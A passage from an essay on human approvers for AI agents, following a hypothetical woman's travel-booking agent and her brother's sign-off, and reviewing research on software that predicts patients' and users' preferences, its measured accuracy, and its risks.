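Ruth's ranking and her limits will sometimes conflict. Suppose the only seat home that day costs $700. Her ranking puts getting home first, but her limits don't allow the purchase. Ruth should add that the limits take priority, or write an exception for the last seat of the day. Otherwise Daniel will have to guess which instruction matters more to her, and software may choose differently.

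Ruth names a second approver because the person she prefers may not be the one who ends up deciding. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a study of 39 incapacitated patients whose living wills were in their records. In 30 cases, someone other than the person the patient had appointed made the decisions. Joan, the friend who helps with Ruth's accounts, needs the same instructions as Daniel. If each has 15 minutes to respond, both can have a turn before an OpenClaw request expires.

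The standard is there because vague directives make people more likely to read their own preferences into them, according to Fagerlin and Schneider. "Do what's best" would let Daniel call the cheap flight best. With "Choose what I would choose", he at least knows whose preferences to use, though the trial by Ditto's team suggests that the instruction won't make him much better at knowing what they are. Ruth should attach her last ten bookings, since people often communicate their tastes better by showing their choices than by describing them.

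She has to spell out Daniel's leeway because patients differ widely in how much they want to give, and he can't safely assume that she is like most of them. Her wording lets him act on a new discharge date, which she couldn't have planned for, but not on his long-standing opinion that direct flights cost too much.

Ruth asks to be texted because her preferences may change while she is in hospital. Fagerlin and Schneider describe a study in which patients' desire for life-sustaining treatment fell after they went into hospital, then returned almost to its earlier level within three to six months. Her wish to pay for comfort could also grow or weaken. If she is awake, her answer today is a better guide to what she wants than the instructions she wrote last week.

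Before the operation, Ruth and Daniel can test the draft instructions on some of the agent's old proposals. If he would refuse a flight that she thinks the instructions clearly allow, she can fix the wording then. She should also enter the limits in the agent's settings or a payment mandate where she can. Each approval request should include the instructions that apply, because Daniel is unlikely to search his email for them when he has 15 minutes to answer.

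The expiry date keeps an instruction for one difficult week from applying to her holidays next year. A person with early dementia may need a rule that doesn't expire. If he tells his agent never to send money to strangers, the rule could expire after he has lost the ability to renew it. He could keep that rule in force indefinitely and ask his daughter to review the others every six months.

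## Software that predicts the principal

Ruth has instructed Daniel to choose what she would choose, and software may be able to predict that better than he can. Researchers have mostly developed preference predictors for patients who can't speak for themselves, but an agent that can read Ruth's bookings and messages also has the data to build one for her.

### From survey answers to a person's own data

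Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor in 2014. Researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in imagined situations and record facts about them, such as their age (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, 2026). Software would use the correlations between these facts and people's answers to predict what a particular patient would have wanted. Unlike the 2007 population rule, which gave every patient in the same situation the same answer, the predictor could give different answers for a man of 50 and a woman of 85.

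The software couldn't distinguish two 85-year-old women with the same recorded facts. If 80% of such women would refuse a ventilator, it would predict refusal for all of them and be wrong about the other 20%. Critics also objected that even a correct prediction would be based on the groups a patient belonged to, not on anything she valued.

Earp's team responded in 2024 by proposing the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. Developers would start with a large language model, the kind of AI that writes a chatbot's replies by repeatedly predicting what comes next. They would train it further, or fine-tune it, on data such as the patient's own emails, health records and questionnaire answers, which would shift its predictions toward patterns in that data. The team was still working on a prototype in 2026. In *Patient preference predictors revisited*, Ferrario and colleagues (2025)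 describe a "race for Px" toward ever more personal predictors.

Developers can also leave the model unchanged and put the person's past answers in the prompt, which is cheaper. Most tests so far have used this method or simpler statistics.

### How well predictors have done

Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, built what they describe as the first proof of concept for predicting patients' preferences with machine learning. They used survey data from 1,811 Swiss people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic data, another used information that health records are likely to contain, and the third used richer information about the person's preferences. The researchers split the data into five parts, trained each model on four and tested it on the fifth,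 then rotated the parts. The best average accuracy was 70.6%, and all three models predicted participants' choices more accurately than the participants' partners did.

This is a fair test because the models predicted answers they hadn't seen and the partners predicted for the same people. But it covers only one treatment, and 70.6% is more impressive if people were evenly split on resuscitation than if most gave the same answer. The partners also did worse than the model that used only demographic data, so the models' advantage is partly due to partners predicting badly.

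GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, has done about as well on treatment choices. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested it on 50 synthetic patients generated from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in survival, side effects and cost. After reading 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 64% with ten examples and 53% with five, barely better than chance. It did better when the two treatments were more obviously different.

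The same team's follow-up, *CAN AI LEARN PATIENT PREFERENCES?*, used 605 synthetic patients choosing between donor kidneys. GPT-4 predicted their choices correctly 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice and 80.0% after seeing five. It can't have learned much about a patient from one choice, so most of its accuracy presumably came from recognising which kidney people in general would prefer. Both studies used synthetic patients, and real people's choices may be less regular than those generated from a statistical model.

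*Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) shows that a language model doesn't always learn a person's preferences from examples. The researchers showed language models 20 of a person's decisions about which patient should receive a kidney, then asked them to predict that person's other decisions. The examples barely helped. A small neural network fitted to the same 20 decisions predicted about 82% of the person's other choices, or 76% in a version that allowed indecision, so the examples contained enough information and the language models failed to use it. Newer models may do better, as Claude did with people's lottery choices, but a simple formula for how much Ruth pays to avoid a connection could well predict her flight choices better than a chatbot that has read all her email.

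Earp and colleagues are most hopeful about a study by researchers at Stanford and Google DeepMind. An AI system interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each, and language models then used the interviews to answer survey questions as those people would. The models scored about 85%, which is their rate of agreement with each person divided by the person's rate of agreement with their own answers two weeks later. If people repeated 80% of their answers, for example, a score of 85% would mean that the models matched 68% of people's answers (0.85 × 0.8). Earp and colleagues rightly suggest that 85% accuracy on medical choices would be much better than most surrogates manage, but the interview study doesn't show that anyone is close to that.

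### Why 86.7% agreement is weaker evidence

*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2026), a study in Singapore, reports the most flattering figure. Fifteen people aged 40 and over each trained an AI system, ACPAgent, to speak for them. They entered the activities and goals of care that mattered to them, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then considered five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each, they decided whether they wanted CPR, then read ACPAgent's recommendation and reasons, and said whether they agreed with the recommendation. They agreed in 65 of 75 cases (86.7%).

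ACPAgent had matched the participant's own earlier choice in only 56 of those cases, or 74.7% of all 75. In the other nine, the participant had chosen the opposite but agreed with ACPAgent after reading the reasons. By my count of the individual decisions, giving everyone the most common answer to each scenario would have matched 53 of the 75.

ACPAgent therefore got only three more decisions right than a rule that ignored the individual.

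In a blind prediction, the person answers before the software can influence them. If they agree after reading the software's reasons, that can mean the software captured their values, but it can also mean that the reasons were persuasive or that the person was being polite. Kenny Choo, who led the team, makes a similar point in Asia Research News' *Speaking for patients who cannot speak for themselves*, cautioning against treating 86.7% as a measure of success. In the nine cases where participants came to agree with the software, the second answer may have been wiser than the first. But an unconscious patient can't read the reasons and change her mind, so a system that acted for her would have overruled her last known choice.

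Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, shows that people can be satisfied with a predictor that is only partly accurate. Twelve people in the UK helped write descriptions of themselves for AI agents that would represent their views on home energy. They tested the agents on a few scenarios and corrected them, and ten strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Fell then gave each person and their agent the same new scenarios separately, and their answers matched only in part.

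The mismatches had a pattern that no participant could have noticed from their own agent alone. The agents never chose "neither", although people sometimes did, and the agents' answers varied much less than the people's. One plan would slow electric car charging when renewable power was scarce. Every agent that took the opposite side from its human supported the plan, while the humans worried about needing the car in a hurry. Agents did best where most people agreed, so Ruth's approval of a predictor is weak evidence that it would get her unusual preferences right. She should write down her answers to some old proposals before she sees its predictions.

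### Predicting what people let agents do

For agents, the best evidence is the study of data access by Wu and colleagues, whose system correctly predicted 85.1% of people's decisions. The system gives a language model some facts about the user and their earlier decisions, such as refusing to give a tax app their social security number. Separate software finds users with similar histories and, when its confidence is high enough, adds what they decided. The language model then predicts whether the user would allow a request for data.

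The paper also reports 94.4% accuracy for high-confidence predictions, but these cover only 25.9% of requests. Someone would still have to decide the rest or accept less reliable predictions.

| Method | Share of requests covered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full system, high-confidence predictions only | 25.9% | 94.4% |
| Full system, all other predictions | 74.1% | About 82% |
| Full system, everything | 100% | 85.1% |
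| System without the user's earlier decisions | 100% | 66.9% |
| Always allow | 100% | 69.3% |

The 82% follows from the other figures. The last row comes from the test data, in which people allowed 5,244 of 7,563 requests. Without a user's history, the system was slightly less accurate than allowing every request would have been. History from one to four of the user's queries raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

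Wu and colleagues' test also covered only the "always share" and "never share" answers, which made up a little under half of the total. In the rest, participants answered yes or no but wanted to be asked again next time. Their preferences in those cases may have been less settled, and so were probably harder to predict.

As an approver, this system would wrongly refuse 14.8% of the requests a user wanted and wrongly allow 15.2% of those the user didn't. If Ruth wants 90% of her agent's proposals, an approver with that record is worth having if a bad action does at least about 1.6 times as much harm as a good one does good. The threshold was 4.2 for the approver who is right 68% of the time. The system's accuracy varied widely with the kind of information involved. It was right every time about sharing hobbies but only 59.1% of the time about payment details, where it refused seven in eight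 of the requests people would have allowed. Ruth's agent can't get her home if the system refuses to let it use her card.

Matching people's decisions is also a questionable goal for a predictor, because some of those decisions rest on misunderstandings. When participants wrongly believed that a task needed a piece of data, they shared it about 78% of the time. A predictor that learns from those decisions will repeat the mistake and be scored as accurate, even though the person might have refused if they had understood the request.

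### Unnecessary or unhelpful

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personal predictor is unnecessary when the person's data includes clear evidence of what she wanted, because her family and doctors should look at that evidence directly. On this argument, the predictor is unhelpful when such evidence is missing, because it fills the gap with patterns from its general training and produces a guess that looks personal but is based on the population.

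Her example is Alice, who is unconscious after a car crash and would be paralysed if she survived. Suppose Alice wrote to a close friend a month earlier that she could imagine nothing worse than being paralysed and "hooked to a machine". A fine-tuned model might correctly predict that she would refuse life support, but someone who reads the message can also see when she wrote it, to whom, and whether she was joking. If Alice never wrote anything relevant, the model will still produce an answer. If she spent years repeating her church's teaching against withdrawing life support, but recently told a friend that she had doubts, the model will probably give more weight to the view she expressed more often.

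Marchegiani would instead build a retriever, which searches a person's messages and quotes relevant statements on both sides, with dates and sources. For Ruth's bundle of extras, this would work better than a prediction. Her purchases suggest she wants it, but a retriever could show Daniel her message complaining about the countdown clock. It could also show him what she wrote about him to Joan. Marchegiani accepts that retrieval exposes more private information, and suggests that an impartial person could review the results first.

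Earp and colleagues published their reply to critics a month before Marchegiani's paper, but it discusses many of the same issues. Other critics had warned that a fine-tuned model could fall back on the views most common in its general training. Earp and colleagues treat this as a technical problem, since developers can choose how strongly the personal data changes the model. They want to build a P4 and test it. They add that a P4 could give reasons for its predictions, for example by citing a 1990 email in which a man said he would never want to live in his friend's father's condition.

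Some evidence supports the worry about fallback. Fell's agents kept supporting cheaper energy tariffs for poorer households until their descriptions stated outright that the person preferred other kinds of help. *The Value Sensitivity Gap (2026)* found that language models giving clinical advice have different default views on how aggressively to treat, and shift unevenly when told a patient's values. Neither result comes from a fine-tuned P4, so Earp and colleagues are right that the P4 needs its own test. But the email example partly supports Marchegiani's point, because someone who has found and checked the email may not need the prediction.

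Her dilemma is weaker when the evidence is a pattern of choices rather than a statement. Suppose Ruth has paid $60, $120 and $200 to avoid connections but refused to pay $400. No single choice shows whether she would pay $250, but her own choices together support a good estimate. The small neural network in *Who Gets the Kidney?* did something similar with 20 decisions. Ruth could therefore use a predictor for choices she makes often and a retriever for things she has said only once or twice.

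### Predictions without reasons

Some critics think that respecting a patient requires understanding why she wanted something, and that software can't do this. Earp and colleagues reply that it helps to know whether a patient would want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, even if nobody knows why. They also doubt that surrogates usually understand a patient's reasons, since surrogates so often get the patient's wishes wrong.

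This reply works well for a decision that closely resembles earlier ones. Daniel can approve an aisle seat without knowing why Ruth likes them. Reasons matter more when something has changed. If Ruth avoids connections because she hates hurrying between gates, a four-hour stopover might suit her, but if she is afraid of take-offs, it won't help. If a predictor reports only "92% direct", Daniel can't tell which reason applies. If it also generates a reason, that reason may be wrong, so he should check it against something Ruth said or did.

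Earp and colleagues also agree with a critic, Schwan, that a P4 should identify the treatment that fits a person's deeper values, even where fear or weakness of will would lead them to choose something else. That avoids repeating choices people regret, but it makes accuracy much harder to measure. The tests so far compare predictions with what people chose. If the predictor is supposed to depart from some of those choices, a mismatch might be either an error or intended.

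### Software that shapes the wishes it records

Predictors can also become accurate by changing what the person thinks. One participant in Sim and colleagues' study said ACPAgent gave her words for what she was feeling, and Choo told Asia Research News, "If a system supplies the words, it also shapes them." Some of Fell's participants preferred their agent's answer to their own, and a few changed their view to match it.

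Earp and colleagues don't answer this objection directly. Their closest reply is to critics who questioned authenticity because people present a polished version of themselves on social media. They answer that people do the same when they plan their care with family or doctors. That is true, and a doctor's questions can shape a patient's wishes too. But a doctor doesn't talk to millions of people, and Fell's agents leaned in the same direction. People with unusual wishes have the most to lose if such systems nudge everyone toward the same moderate, reasonable-sounding views.

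Earp and colleagues also welcome a proposal to use a P4 to draft an advance directive for the person to correct while they still can. This would help people who would otherwise never write one, and the person's approval would give the document an authority that a prediction lacks. But the software would also be most likely to shape the person's wishes when used this way. Asking for the person's own answers before showing the draft would reduce that risk, and keeping both versions would let a surrogate see what had changed.

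### Why surrogates gained so little

A study from August 2026 compared surrogates with a predictor trained through dilemmas, using 12 pairs of people. The predictor was right 81.7% of the time, and surrogates on their own were right 55.0% of the time. Surrogates who saw the predictor's output were right 61.7% of the time, a gain of 6.7 percentage points. They would have gained 26.7 points by copying its output.

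For yes-or-no decisions, surrogates would produce that result if they switched to the system's answer in a quarter of the cases where they disagreed with it, and were no better than chance at telling when it was right. With only 12 pairs, the true effect could be much larger or smaller, but there are several plausible reasons for it to be small. People overestimate how well they know their relatives, so a wife who sees a surprising prediction may conclude that the software is wrong about her husband. Unless she has seen how accurate it has been, she has no particular reason to trust it over her own judgment. Even if she believes the prediction, she may be unable to act on it if it means letting him die.

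The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong told Kusterbeck, writing for Relias Media, that surrogates and doctors could give such predictions "some weight". How much weight depends on how reliable each side is. Suppose Ruth has lifted her $500 limit and a well-tested predictor gives an 85% chance that she wants the direct flight. Daniel, who is right about 70% of the time, thinks she doesn't. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that she wants it is:

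(0.85 × 0.3) ÷ (0.85 × 0.3 + 0.15 × 0.7) = 71%

He needed to be 57% sure to approve the flight, so he should approve it despite his doubts. But suppose he disagrees with the software because Ruth told him this morning that she would rather save the money, and he is right 98% of the time when he has information like that. The chance that she wants the flight then falls to about 10%, and he should refuse. If he has only read the same booking history as the software, his opinion adds very little either way.

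An approval request could reflect this by asking Daniel for his own prediction first, then showing him the software's estimate and its past accuracy for similar purchases. If the two predictions differ, it could ask, "What do you know that isn't in Ruth's records?" A vague sense that $600 is a lot for a flight wouldn't be a good answer.

### What is left for Daniel

If the software predicts Ruth's preferences better than Daniel does, he should mostly leave that to the software and look for facts it doesn't have. He can phone the ward and find out that her discharge has moved to Sunday, or check whether the fare includes a suitcase. Without these facts, even a perfect predictor of Ruth's taste would be predicting her answer to the wrong question.

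Even a high-confidence prediction of Ruth's preferences can't authorise a fare above her limit or excuse a lie to her landlord. Software can help to check limits and flag possible harm, and may do so more consistently than Daniel, but those checks should be separate from the prediction, and an action should have to pass them however high its preference score.

Someone also has to answer for the result. Earp and colleagues want families and medical teams to remain responsible for treatment decisions, and some of Sim and colleagues' participants imagined a proxy that acts with human sign-off. But if Daniel can't tell a good prediction from a bad one, his sign-off does little good, and he would take the blame for software mistakes he couldn't prevent. He needs to see the evidence, have time to question it, and be able to refuse or contact Ruth.

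Some principals have no relative like Daniel to approve actions for them. Choo points out that for a growing number of people, the alternative to AI is a stranger or nobody at all. A good prediction would help a paid reviewer who has never met Ruth far more than it would help her brother, and the reviewer has less reason to think they know better. But the reviewer is also less likely to hear that her plans have changed, so when a prediction is uncertain or the stakes are high, they should contact Ruth or someone who has spoken to her that day.
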